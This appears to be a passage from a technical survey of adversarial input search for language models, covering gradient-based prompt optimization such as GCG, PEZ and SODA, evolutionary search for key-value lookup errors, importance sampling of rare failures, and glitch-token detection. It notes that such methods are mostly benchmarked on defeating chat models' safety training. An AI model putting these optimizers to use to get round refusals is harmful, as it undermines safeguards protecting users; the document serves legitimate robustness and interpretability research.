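Another family of methods treats the embeddings as ordinary numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent in many small steps. The optimized vectors are hard to convert back to real tokens. A vector halfway between the embeddings of `C` and `F` might disrupt a lookup head very effectively, but it matches no token, so it can't be typed as input. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, note that replacing each vector with its nearest token only after optimization makes the result much worse.

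Projecting onto the nearest token after every step has the opposite fault, which is that it can undo small steps. If two tokens lie on a line at 0 and 1 and each step is 0.1, the first step leads from 0 to 0.1, the projection returns it to 0, and the search never moves. PEZ, the method Wen, Jain and colleagues propose, keeps a continuous copy of each vector that it doesn't project. It computes the gradient at the token nearest to the copy, but applies the step to the copy. After six steps in the same direction, the copy has reached 0.6, and the nearest token is the one at 1.

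García-Carrasco and colleagues used this method for their acronym search in GPT-2 Small. They multiplied the gradient by a mask of ones and zeros so that only the chosen positions changed. A similar mask would keep `C 3` and the final `C` fixed in the lookup list. The projection should also consider only the allowed nouns, since the nearest token to a word's embedding is often the same word capitalized or without its leading space, which could create a duplicate key.

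PEZ needs one forward and one backward pass per step and doesn't test alternative candidates. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, PEZ can run about 86 steps with the compute of one GCG step. But because it relies on the gradient alone to choose each update, saturated attention affects it at least as badly as it affects GCG.

A search can also optimize a probability distribution over tokens at each position, as GBDA does in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). The input is then a weighted mixture of embeddings, and the search gradually shifts the weights. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent variant called SODA. It starts with equal weights for all tokens. At every step, it shrinks the underlying variables slightly and checks whether the top-weighted tokens already solve the problem. It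 clears the optimizer's running averages of past gradients every 50 steps and restarts from random values every 1,500 steps.

### Comparisons on neutral tasks

Most comparisons of these methods measure how well they find prompts that defeat a chat model's safety training, and success there depends partly on how the model was taught to refuse. Two recent comparisons use tasks that don't involve refusal.

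Skapars and colleagues tested how often SODA, PEZ and GCG could recover the exact input to a 33-million-parameter model from its output. The inputs were random strings of one to ten tokens, and the methods had similar computing time. Given all the logits for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5 percent of the inputs, PEZ 14.1 percent and GCG 11.8 percent. Given only the 25 tokens that the model generated, SODA recovered 3.6 percent, GCG 1.7 percent and PEZ 0.9 percent.

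The second test is more like a search for lookup errors. Its loss was the gap between the probabilities of the model's top token and the required token, which is nearly a margin. Its success rates are weak evidence about lookup, though, because the search had to find one particular string, whereas a search for errors can accept any list that fails. The finding that the best method depends on the loss does carry over. SODA's large lead came from a loss that compared about 50,000 logits at once and was zero only for the right input, while a margin depends on only two logits.

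Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with three other methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. One of them, BEAST, uses no gradients. It builds a text from left to right, sampling likely next tokens from the model and keeping the texts that score best. GCG found a stronger activation than BEAST for 56 percent of the features, but its advantage was in the early layers, and BEAST did better in the last ones. ADAPT, their own method, begins with a search like BEAST and then mixes gradient-chosen replacements with tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It beat GCG on 70 percent of the features. The margin of a lookup depends on the output of the last layer, so GCG's weakness in the late layers is a reason to mix in candidates from another source.

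No published study appears to have run GCG on exact copying of longer strings or on key-value lookup. The closest work is the projection search on acronyms and Wu and colleagues' gradient search for single tokens that a model cannot repeat. We therefore don't know how often GCG would find an error in a list like the running example.

### Runs that get stuck

A run has reached a local minimum when no single replacement lowers the loss, although some combination of replacements would. Suppose the margin is 3. Changing `F` alone raises it to 3.5, changing `D` alone raises it to 3.2, and changing both lowers it to −0.5. A search that makes one change at a time and judges each by its immediate effect will make neither. In the log, the best loss stays level for hundreds of steps while other runs from the same list reach much lower losses.

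Such differences between runs are common. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts, on 50 features chosen to include many difficult ones. The gap between the best and worst run from the same start was typically a fifth of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text the model had written led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

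The simplest remedy is to restart the search. If each run has a one-in-five chance of reaching an error, ten independent runs have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. For the lookup list, it makes sense to draw 1,000 random sets of distractor nouns, measure the margin for each, and start from the ten with the lowest margins. This screening takes about as much compute as four steps of GCG.

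Replacing two tokens at once can also help. The three changeable keys form three pairs, and with 5,000 nouns for each key there are 75 million double replacements, too many to test. Keeping only the 16 best-ranked tokens at each position reduces that to 768. The estimated effect of a pair is the sum of its two single estimates, so we can't use the gradient to tell which tokens work well together. We can only learn that by testing the pairs exactly.

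Beam search is an alternative that still changes one token at a time. HotFlip keeps several partly changed texts, computes a fresh gradient for each, and continues from all of them. It can therefore keep a change that looks second-best at first but becomes useful after a later change. In the news experiment, beam search did better than greedy search. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of the articles, even when success required a confidence of at least 0.9 in the wrong answer.

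### Flat gradients

A run can also stall because the gradient contains almost no information, as in the second column of the table above. The estimated changes are then tiny, and tokens from the gradient's pool lower the loss no more often than tokens drawn at random. It is easy to check this during the run by drawing 192 of the 256 candidates from the pool and 64 from the whole noun list. If the random ones win a quarter of the steps, the gradient is contributing nothing. The random candidates also give the search a way forward in the meantime. (A gradient of exactly zero may be good news, since the margin loss is flat once the wrong token leads by the required amount.)

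For a saturated head, a better remedy is to change the objective to use the scores that go into the softmax, since the softmax causes the flatness. In the worked example, the correct key's score minus the distractor's is 4 before the replacement and −0.5 after it. This difference falls by exactly one for each unit added to the distractor's score, so the estimate is right however sharp the head is. In a model that uses an induction circuit, the relevant scores belong to the value tokens, so the search would try to raise the score at `9` relative to the score at `3` when the final `C` is the query.

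This only works if the researcher knows which head does the lookup. In a real model, earlier layers also transform the embeddings before the head computes its scores, so the scores are not perfectly linear in the embeddings. And the model may still answer correctly when that head attends to the wrong place, because other heads may supply `3`. The researcher should therefore use the attention scores to guide the search and the margin to check whether it has found an error.

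### Successes that are not lookup errors

Some runs score well because a replacement changes the correct answer, which invalidates the test. This is the most likely explanation when the loss collapses in a single step after many steps of slow progress. Shin and colleagues had the reverse problem, since their search for better prompts could score well by inserting common answers into the prompt. They excluded proper nouns and all the answers in the training data from the search.

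Invalid token sequences show up later, when the model gives the right answer on a decoded and re-encoded list that it got wrong during the search. Checking whether decoding and re-encoding returns the same tokens takes much less compute than running the model, so the check belongs in the search loop, before the exact tests. There it can steer the search away from invalid sequences, which a filter at the end can't do.

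Unrestricted searches also favour strange tokens. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find gibberish that had the same effect on a model as a given sentence. In the two models whose training text they could examine, the gibberish relied on rarer tokens than the sentences did. They suggest that the models had not learned these tokens well, which might give the tokens more influence on the search. A lookup failure caused by such a token may therefore reflect how poorly the model learned the token more than a weakness in its lookup.

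A common precaution is a fluency penalty, which adds to the loss a multiple of the input tokens' average negative log-probability under a language model. The evidence for it is mixed. Cardoso and colleagues found that stronger penalties made GCG's results worse, and that a moderate one didn't make the texts easier to interpret. Skapars and colleagues found that the penalty raised SODA's success rate from 95.7 to 98.1 percent when the hidden inputs were children's stories like the model's training text, but lowered it from 79.5 to 75.3 percent when they were random tokens. This is consistent with the penalty helping only when the target is natural text. If a penalty is necessary, it can start near zero and increase during the run, as in ADAPT, so that it doesn't block early exploration.

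The fluency penalty is a poor fit for key-value lists. A list of unrelated nouns is never fluent, and one of the easiest ways to make it more predictable is to repeat words, since transformers predict repetition well. The penalty would therefore push the search towards near-duplicate keys. Restricting replacements to a fixed set of common nouns keeps out strange tokens without this side effect. A penalty makes more sense when the search changes filler sentences between the list and the query.

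### The same failure again and again

Fifty restarts may return fifty failing lists that all contain the same noun as a distractor key. That could be a real weakness, but it is only one finding. Counting how often each token occurs among the failures quickly reveals this repetition, as does restoring the original keys one at a time to see which replacements the error depends on.

The researcher can then ban the noun and search again. If the failures stop, the noun was the cause. If they continue with other nouns, the search has found a second kind of failure. It also helps to start from lists with different correct keys and to aim some runs at `2`, some at `9` and some at `1`.

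Methods that keep many candidates at once need a further safeguard, because descendants of one good candidate can soon take all the places. ADAPT divides its candidates into three groups with separate starting points and reserves places for the best members of each. A user can merge the groups late in the run, but this makes the results less varied.

### Random replacement as a baseline

A search can succeed even if the gradient didn't help. To test whether it did, one can repeat the search with candidates drawn at random from the allowed tokens, keeping everything else the same, including the starting lists, rules and restarts. With equal compute, the random search gets slightly more candidates per step, because GCG's forward and backward pass for the gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes. A fair comparison therefore gives GCG 256 candidates per step and random replacement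 259.

This baseline may be hard to beat in a small search space. With three positions and 5,000 nouns, 259 random draws cover 1.7 percent of all single replacements at every step, and the chance that at least one draw is among the best 1 percent is about 93 percent. The gradient matters more when useful replacements are much rarer than 1 percent, or when the search covers many positions and the full vocabulary.

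This comparison still gives no information when both versions find nothing. Skapars and colleagues estimate how likely a search is to miss an existing input by running it on problems with known solutions. SODA finds about 90 percent of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so a failure to find one in that time is fairly strong evidence against a four-token solution. A researcher studying lookup could do the same by training a small model to answer wrongly whenever two particular nouns appear as keys, then counting how many search runs find the pair. The detection rate would apply only to errors that are about as hard to find, and a planted rule may be easier or harder to find than a natural weakness.

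## Evolutionary search and importance sampling

Unlike GCG, an evolutionary search doesn't need access to the model's weights and isn't limited to replacing tokens in place. It keeps a population of lists, changes them at random, runs the model on the results, and continues from the lists with the lowest margins. A researcher can use importance sampling to estimate how often the errors the search finds would occur by chance. This method draws inputs from a distribution in which errors are common, then corrects for the difference from ordinary inputs.

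### An evolutionary loop for the lookup list

The simplest search without gradients is random search, which draws lists independently and keeps those with the lowest margins. Suppose a lookup fails only when two particular nouns are both among the three distractor keys. With 5,000 nouns to choose from, a random list contains both with a probability of about 2.4 in ten million, so random search needs around four million draws. If either noun alone lowers the margin, a search that modifies its best lists needs far fewer. It finds one of the two nouns after about 800 random lists, and the other after about 7,500 random replacements in that list. If neither noun has any effect without the other, the margin can't identify lists that contain one of them, and random search does about as well as modifying the best lists.

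For the running example, the loop could look like this:

```
population = 64 valid lists with random distractor nouns
repeat 1000 times:
    children = []
    repeat 256 times:
        parent = the lowest-margin list of 4 drawn from the population
        child = a copy of parent
        3 times in 10: cross child with a second parent
        make one random change to child:
            replace a distractor key with another noun    (7 in 10)
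            move a key-value pair to another place        (2 in 10)
            copy a distractor pair to another place       (1 in 10)
        if child is valid, add it to children
    run the model on every child to get its margin
    save every child with a negative margin
    rank population and children together, lowest margin first
    population = the first 64, skipping any list with a noun
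                 that 8 chosen lists already contain
```

These settings are only a starting point. They take up to 256,000 runs of the model, about as many as 1,000 steps of GCG.

The positional mechanism is least reliable in the middle of a list, so a search might lower the margin just by moving `C 3` there. Copying `F 9` breaks the earlier rule against repeated keys, although `C` still has only one value. A researcher who allows copies of whole distractor pairs should record the resulting failures separately and limit the number of pairs so that the lists don't keep growing.

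Crossover combines two lists, and the obvious way to do it breaks the test. Take these parents:

`A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`

`H 9 K 2 M 1 C 3 C`

If the program cuts both parents after the second pair and swaps the ends, one child contains `C 3` twice and the other is `H 9 K 2 F 9 D 1 C`, whose final `C` matches no key. A safer method takes the order of the pairs from one parent and the key for each wrong value from either parent. This might give `K 2 C 3 F 9 M 1 C`, in which `3` is still the only correct answer. The program then only has to check that no key has two different values.

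The last line of the loop is the diversity rule, which stops the descendants of one good list from filling all 64 places. Another option is to reserve places for lists on which `2`, `9` or `1` is the closest wrong answer, so that the search looks for all three kinds of error.

### When to search without gradients

An evolutionary search may be the only choice for a closed model. It can compute the margin without logits, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. As long as the model answers correctly, the search needs only the two highest log-probabilities, which some providers return. If a provider returns only text, the researcher can sample several answers to each list and use the share of wrong ones as the score. With a margin of 3 over a single competitor, about 5 percent of samples will be wrong at the standard temperature of 1,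 and 18 percent at a temperature of 2. This score can guide the search before the model's most likely answer is wrong, but each list takes 20 or more runs.

Structural edits are another reason to search without gradients. A gradient doesn't estimate the effect of moving a pair, which changes several positions at once, or of inserting one, which shifts everything after it. A forward pass measures the effect of any such edit.

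Evolutionary search also has trouble with saturated attention heads, so flat gradients are a weaker reason to use it than they might seem. A forward pass would reveal a replacement that draws the head's attention away from the correct key, but the search has to find that replacement first. If the correct key has a score of 10, a distractor with a score of 5 takes only 0.7 percent of the attention weight, and one with a score of 8 takes 12 percent. Most nouns therefore look equally harmless, and the search has little to guide it until it tries one whose score is already close to the correct key's.

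### Trading the margin against fluency

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, combined the two approaches. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization, uses gradients to propose replacements, as GCG does, so it doesn't work on closed models. The evolutionary part is the population. Each of its eight places has a different weight $\lambda$ on fluency and keeps the prompt that maximizes

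$$f(x)-\lambda H(x),$$

where $f$ is the objective and $H$ is the average negative log-probability of the prompt's tokens. GCG is the special case with one place and $\lambda=0$. A single run thus returns a range of prompts, from fluent ones with a modest effect to gibberish with a strong one.

In one experiment, they searched for 12-token prompts after which Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, would write a chosen word. The objective was the logit of that word minus the highest other logit, so a positive value means success. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is $e^{H}$. These are some of the results for "dog":

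| Perplexity of the prompt | Logit of "dog" minus the highest other logit |
|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 |
| 91 | 0.97 |
| 208 | 3.24 |
| 18,840 | 4.62 |

The second prompt is fairly ordinary, since its perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above the average for 12-token pieces of the training text. The last prompt has about 90 times the perplexity of the third, but its objective is only 1.4 higher. Finding errors only requires the objective to cross zero, so there is little reason to continue the search as far as the last prompt.

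Thompson and colleagues rejected any prompt that contained the target word. Without this rule, the search often just repeated the target word, which works because the model copies words from its prompt.

Their method also restarts every 30 rounds by picking a random weight $\lambda$, keeping the best prompt for that weight and discarding the rest. Within about ten rounds, the prompts are typically better than before the restart across the whole range of $\lambda$. Results still varied widely between runs. In 60 runs on one neuron, the strongest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

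For a list of unrelated nouns, the same population could instead trade the margin against the number of changed keys. One place in the population would be open to any failing list, while another would be reserved for errors caused by a single changed key, which are easier to explain.

*ContextBench* (2025) adds two ways to make the prompts more fluent, which could help in a search over filler sentences. In one, a language model periodically writes variations of the current prompts, which then join the population. In the other, the search freezes the tokens with the strongest effect, and a gap-filling model rewrites the text around them. A lookup test would also have to freeze the key-value pairs and the query, since rewriting them could change the correct answer.

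### From failures to frequencies

Importance sampling uses two distributions. The reference distribution $p$ describes the inputs of interest, and the proposal distribution $q$ makes errors more common. The researcher draws $N$ inputs from $q$ and weights each failing input by how much less likely it is under $p$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[x\text{ fails}]\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_n)}{q(x_n)}\,\mathbf 1[x_n\text{ fails}],\qquad x_n\sim q.$$

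The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions equals the true frequency, provided that $q$ can produce every failing input that $p$ can.

Suppose that an error needs one particular token at position 5 and another at position 9. Under $p$, each has a probability of 0.001 and the two are independent, so the error occurs once in a million inputs. A random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss it. If $q$ raises both probabilities to 0.1, one sample in a hundred fails, which gives about 100 errors in 10,000. Each has a weight of

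$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.1}\right)^2=0.0001.$$

The estimate is therefore $100\times0.0001/10{,}000$, or one in a million. The number of errors varies by about 10 from one set of 10,000 inputs to the next, so the estimate is accurate to about 10 percent. Random sampling would need 100 million inputs for the same accuracy.

An evolutionary search can supply the proposal distribution. Suppose it returns several failing lists that have the same two nouns among their distractor keys. The researcher draws 1,000 new lists that contain both nouns, in random places, and a random third key, and 400 of them fail. If the reference distribution draws three nouns at random from 5,000, both nouns appear with probability $2.4\times10^{-7}$. Failing lists that contain both nouns therefore make up about $0.4\times2.4\times10^{-7}$ of all lists, or one in ten million. The frequency of all lookup errors is at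 least that high.

Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding failing inputs can be used for importance sampling in this way, as long as we can compute the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. The loop above doesn't meet this condition because we don't know how likely it was to produce a particular list, so the example draws a new sample instead of counting the failures from the search.

### Wu and Hilton's samplers

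Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. They defined eight reference distributions in which each token is drawn independently. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens and estimated how often the model would rank each target first. The true frequencies, from the brute-force runs of $2^{32}$ inputs, were between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. Each estimate was limited to about $2^{16}$ model runs.

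Their independent-token sampler changes the probability of token $w$ at position $i$ to

$$q_i(w)\propto p_i(w)\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(w)}{T}\right),$$

where $s_i(w)$ is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to putting $w$ there. A lower temperature $T$ strengthens the effect. The sampler starts from the reference distribution, draws 256 inputs, averages their gradients, updates $q$ and repeats this 256 times. Each batch yields an importance-sampling estimate, and the final answer is the average of these estimates.

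The Metropolis–Hastings sampler assigns a probability to the input as a whole:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{z_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the target's logit for the complete input. The sampler can't draw from $q$ directly, so it takes a random walk. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement, and runs the model on the result. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $q$ in the long run. The researchers ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048.

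The following table gives the results for the four-layer model:

| Reference distribution | Best constant | Independent-token | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of hexadecimal strings | 2.48 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Capitalized word pieces from Python code | 2.49 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Python tokens ending with a colon | 2.93 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| Python tokens starting with "if" | 2.65 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
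| "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capitals and punctuation | 2.60 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| English words | 2.70 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Spanish word pieces | 2.64 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| Letter lookup | 2.50 | 2.30 | 0.55 |

The numbers are losses, so lower is better. For a true frequency $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the loss is $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The "best constant" column shows the loss from using the same estimate for every target, which is roughly what random sampling could achieve on this budget.

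The independent-token sampler did slightly better on the one-layer model, with an average loss of 1.37 against 1.55, but worse on the four-layer model, at 1.92 against 1.48. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models. Suppose a target is likely only when the last two letters of the input are the same. A sampler that treats positions independently can make matches common only by favouring one letter at both positions, which neglects matches on the other 25. The Metropolis–Hastings distribution can favour all 26. However, its walk changes one token at a time and has to pass through a mismatch to get from one match to another, so it helps to run many walks. The example is relevant to retrieval because lookup depends on the same kind of match, between a query and a key.

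One weakness of the comparison is that an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and both samplers return zero when they find no failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted using the true frequencies of other targets. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has those frequencies in practice. They scored unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark, using a loss with a large but finite penalty for zero. Metropolis–Hastings still did better than independent-token sampling on the four-layer model and worse on the one-layer model. The true frequencies are also uncertain for rare targets. A target with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so its measured frequency has a standard error of 48 percent.

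### The letter-lookup test

The last distribution in the table is the closest to key-value lookup. Its inputs spell out ARCTHEORY, with each letter followed by "for" and a random word starting with that letter. They begin like "A for American R for Return C for crack" and end with a random letter and "for". A model that has picked up the pattern will usually repeat the word that went with that letter.

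As the number of layers rose from one to two to four, the independent-token sampler's loss rose from 0.80 to 1.64 to 2.30. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler's loss fell from 1.23 to 1.05 to 0.55, the lowest for any method on any distribution. A loss of 0.55 would result if every estimate were about 2.5 times too low, or 3.6 times too high. The change with depth is consistent with the models using induction circuits, which need at least two layers, although the researchers didn't test whether they did.

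These results show how well a sampler can estimate the probability of a particular output token, but not how often lookup fails, because a rare output can be correct. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the random words for A is "Aardvark", and that the model always looks words up perfectly. The final letter is A once in 26 inputs, so the model will correctly answer "Aardvark" about once in 2.6 million inputs, which is well within the range of frequencies that Wu and Hilton studied.

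Most of the inputs have no correct answer. ARCTHEORY contains eight different letters, so 18 of the 26 possible final letters match no word in the list, and R matches two. The study also omits targets more common than one in 100,000, and these could include the most frequent wrong answers.

The same sampler could measure lookup errors with a few changes. The final letter would have to be one that occurs exactly once in the list, and an input would count as a failure when the correct word has a negative margin. The proposal would then favour low margins instead of a high target logit:

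$$q(x)\propto p(x)\exp\!\left(-\frac{m(x)}{T}\right).$$

This would cover all wrong answers at once.

### Estimating without a failing input

Some failing inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but we can easily estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random.

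Activation extrapolation applies this idea to ordinary models. It runs the model on random inputs, fits a distribution to the internal vectors or logits, and estimates how often that distribution would produce the rare target output. The better of Wu and Hilton's two versions records the final internal vector for 65,536 inputs and splits each vector into the part along a direction that matters for the target and the remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these for which the target ranks first.

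The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which isn't quite true. In the original comparison, this method did worse than both samplers. Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in its code and scored the unadjusted estimates. It then did much better than both samplers, mainly because it avoids estimates of zero. The margin depends on the penalty they chose for estimates of zero. The method also overestimates, most of all for the rarest outputs.

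Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that approaches the rare output in stages. It starts with 2,000 internal vectors, keeps the 40 percent with the best margin for the target, refills the population with altered copies of them, and repeats. About 23 stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion. This reduces the overestimation, but estimating the probability for the two-layer model takes 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the simpler method.

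Both methods are more useful for checking how often lookup fails than for studying why, because neither returns an input that someone could run or trace to a cause. The artificial vectors also may not correspond to any text.

### Missed failures and the reference distribution

An unbiased estimate can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose a second pair of tokens at positions 5 and 9 also causes an error in one of every million inputs, so the true frequency is two in a million. The proposal in the earlier example favours only the first pair and has a 0.8 percent chance of producing the second pair in 10,000 samples. The other 99.2 percent of the time, the estimate is about one in a million, half the true value. If the second pair does appear, the estimate jumps to about 124 in a million. The estimate is correct on average, but a researcher who runs the test once will almost certainly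 get the low value.

Nothing in the sample reveals the problem. It contains about 100 errors with identical weights, which suggests an accuracy of 10 percent. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the actual variance. If $\mu$ is the true frequency and $r$ is the share of samples that fail, then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac1N\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right).$$

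The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the mix under the reference distribution. It is zero when the first pair is the only cause of errors. With the second pair, it is about 3,080, and the real standard error is about 550 percent of the true frequency. As Yang and colleagues emphasize, you can't tell from the observed weights whether a proposal covers all the failures, because the largest contributions to $\chi^2$ come from failures that the sample is least likely to contain.

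The best defence is to look for other kinds of failure first, for example by banning the tokens already found and searching again. The researcher can then draw half the samples from each pair's proposal. Each pair now causes about 50 errors, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is two in a million. The search might still have missed a third kind of error, so the estimate is best treated as a lower bound.

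The estimate also applies only to the stated reference distribution. In the example, the two tokens are independent. In real text, they might belong to the same subject, so that the second has a probability of 0.2 when the first is present. The same model would then make the error on two inputs out of 10,000, or 200 times as often. If the researcher has kept the failing samples, they can recalculate the weights for another reference distribution without running the model again, but the proposal may cover the failures under that distribution much less well.

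### Dependent tokens and longer outputs

Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the reference distribution, which would give inputs whose tokens depend on one another. Several studies from 2026 develop suitable sampling methods but apply them to outputs. They fix the prompt, sample each token from the model's probabilities, and estimate how often the model produces some rare kind of text.

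In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues sampled 100-token continuations from a small model trained on children's stories. Their method is a random walk over whole texts. Each step cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result to favour extreme values of a chosen score. The method needs only the model's text, so it also works on closed models. One of their scores was reading difficulty. The hardest texts included rare failures in which the model repeated one syllable many times, yet it gave these texts a high probability.

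A walk of this kind has trouble reaching isolated failures. Yang and colleagues report that it found none of their test events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They instead adjust the model's weights until it produces the rare event often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the samples. For events rarer than one in ten million, this took on average over 800 times less compute than random sampling, including the compute for training. The estimates are still rough. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples each, 95 percent of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value.

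*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model more lightly, by adding a vector to its internal activations. The method can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the importance weights from varying too much.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of a rare event without changing the model. The method generates many texts in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to lead to the event. Promising groups get more continuations and the others get fewer, while the total weight of each group stays the same. For example, two promising texts with a weight of 0.001 each might become ten with a weight of 0.0002 each. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping,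 but a poor grouping makes it less accurate.

None of this is necessary for exact copying of a fixed string. One teacher-forced pass gives the probability of each token in the correct copy, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that the model writes the whole copy correctly.

These methods could be more useful for the text before a query. A second model would write filler around a fixed key-value list, and the score would be the margin of the lookup. The version with random cuts always accepts a new ending that lowers the margin, and accepts one that raises it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the walk favours errors. With $\lambda=1$, a rise of 2 would be accepted about 14 percent of the time. None of these studies tested this on lookup.

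## Finding tokens that a model cannot repeat

The simplest copying task is to repeat a single token. Only one position can change, so the search space is the vocabulary, which has between 32,000 and about 262,000 entries in the models discussed here. A researcher can test every entry and compare a search's results with the full list of failures, which isn't possible for lookup lists. The task also produces plenty of errors, because language models' vocabularies contain glitch tokens, which the models can't reliably repeat.

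### How glitch tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, accidentally found tokens that GPT models could not repeat. They had clustered the models' token embeddings and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about. The same odd strings kept appearing, including ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, ` TheNitromeFan` and `cloneembedreportprint`. Many were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

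When asked to repeat ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, ChatGPT returned "distribute", and for ` TheNitromeFan` it returned "182". Rumbelow and Watkins asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it failed on a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problematic tokens. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as `ysics`, which ChatGPT returned as "physics". The other 133 or so led to evasions, insults or unrelated words. The two groups probably fail for different reasons, because a model that returns "physics" has recognized the fragment and completed it, whereas "distribute" has no visible connection with ` SolidGoldMagikarp`.

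Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the tokenizer and the model had learned from different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token, but if the string is almost absent from the model's training data, the model has little chance to learn what the token stands for. The strings' origins fit this account. According to *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, a follow-up post, SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user, and tokens such as `quickShip` came from the code of shopping websites.

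Byte-pair encoding can produce tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data, even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text, because the pieces it merges into longer tokens stay in the vocabulary. For example, the GPT vocabulary contains both ` TheNitrome` and ` TheNitromeFan`. If the shorter string nearly always occurs as part of the longer one, the tokenizer almost never outputs the shorter token.

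### Detecting glitch tokens from their embeddings

A model's weights contain evidence that a token never occurred in training. The loss has no gradient with respect to that token's input embedding, so only weight decay changes it. Weight decay is a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step shrinks the embedding by 0.003 percent, its length after 100,000 steps is about 5 percent of the original.

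The token's output vector, which the model uses to compute its logit, changes differently. For a token $v$ with probability $p_v$, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to its logit is $p_v-1$ when $v$ is the correct next token and $p_v$ otherwise. If $v$ is never correct, the gradient is always positive, so training keeps pushing its logit down. The same happens to every other unused token, which tends to make their output vectors similar. Many models use the same vector for input and output, so their unused tokens' input embeddings become similar too.

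*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses such traces to rank the vocabulary. Its method, Magikarp, computes indicators such as the length of a token's embedding, then runs the model only on the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens. It confirms a token if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent in three prompts designed to make the model repeat it. For OLMo, a model with public training data, the indicators were related to how often each token had occurred in training.

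*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents GlitchHunter, a search method that uses the fact that glitch tokens tend to cluster. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It then tests 5 percent of the tokens in each cluster, discards the clusters in which none of them fails, and repeats the process on the rest until there are no more clusters to discard. On eight models, 99 percent of the tokens it returned were glitch tokens, and it found 63 percent of the glitch tokens in their vocabularies. It took 73 minutes on average, compared with about six hours for testing every token.

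Li and colleagues define glitch tokens more broadly than the other studies discussed so far. They call a token a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters.

### GlitchMiner step by step

GlitchMiner is the gradient search that Wu and colleagues designed for this task. It first removes control symbols, tokens that don't decode to valid text, and tokens that change when decoded and re-encoded. It then searches from a starting token called the pivot, which in the main experiments was the token with the shortest embedding vector.

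1. Put the pivot into a prompt that asks the model to repeat it. The prompt also contains the beginning of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark, so the model's next token should be the pivot.
2. Compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and its gradient with respect to the pivot's embedding.
3. Find the 32 untested tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the pivot's.
4. Estimate the entropy for each of the 32, and select the eight with the highest estimates.
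5. Test the eight with three differently worded prompts. A token counts as a glitch token if the model's top-ranked next token is wrong in all three.
6. Make the one with the highest actual entropy the new pivot, remove all eight from the candidates, and return to step 1.

The estimate in step 4 is the linear approximation that GCG uses, applied to the entropy instead of the loss. GCG searches for one input with a low loss, while GlitchMiner compiles a list of tokens that the model cannot repeat. Any token it selects could belong on that list, so it never tests the same token twice. Testing 1,000 tokens takes 125 rounds. Each round needs one backward pass to select the tokens and up to 24 forward passes to test them, so the selection adds little computation.

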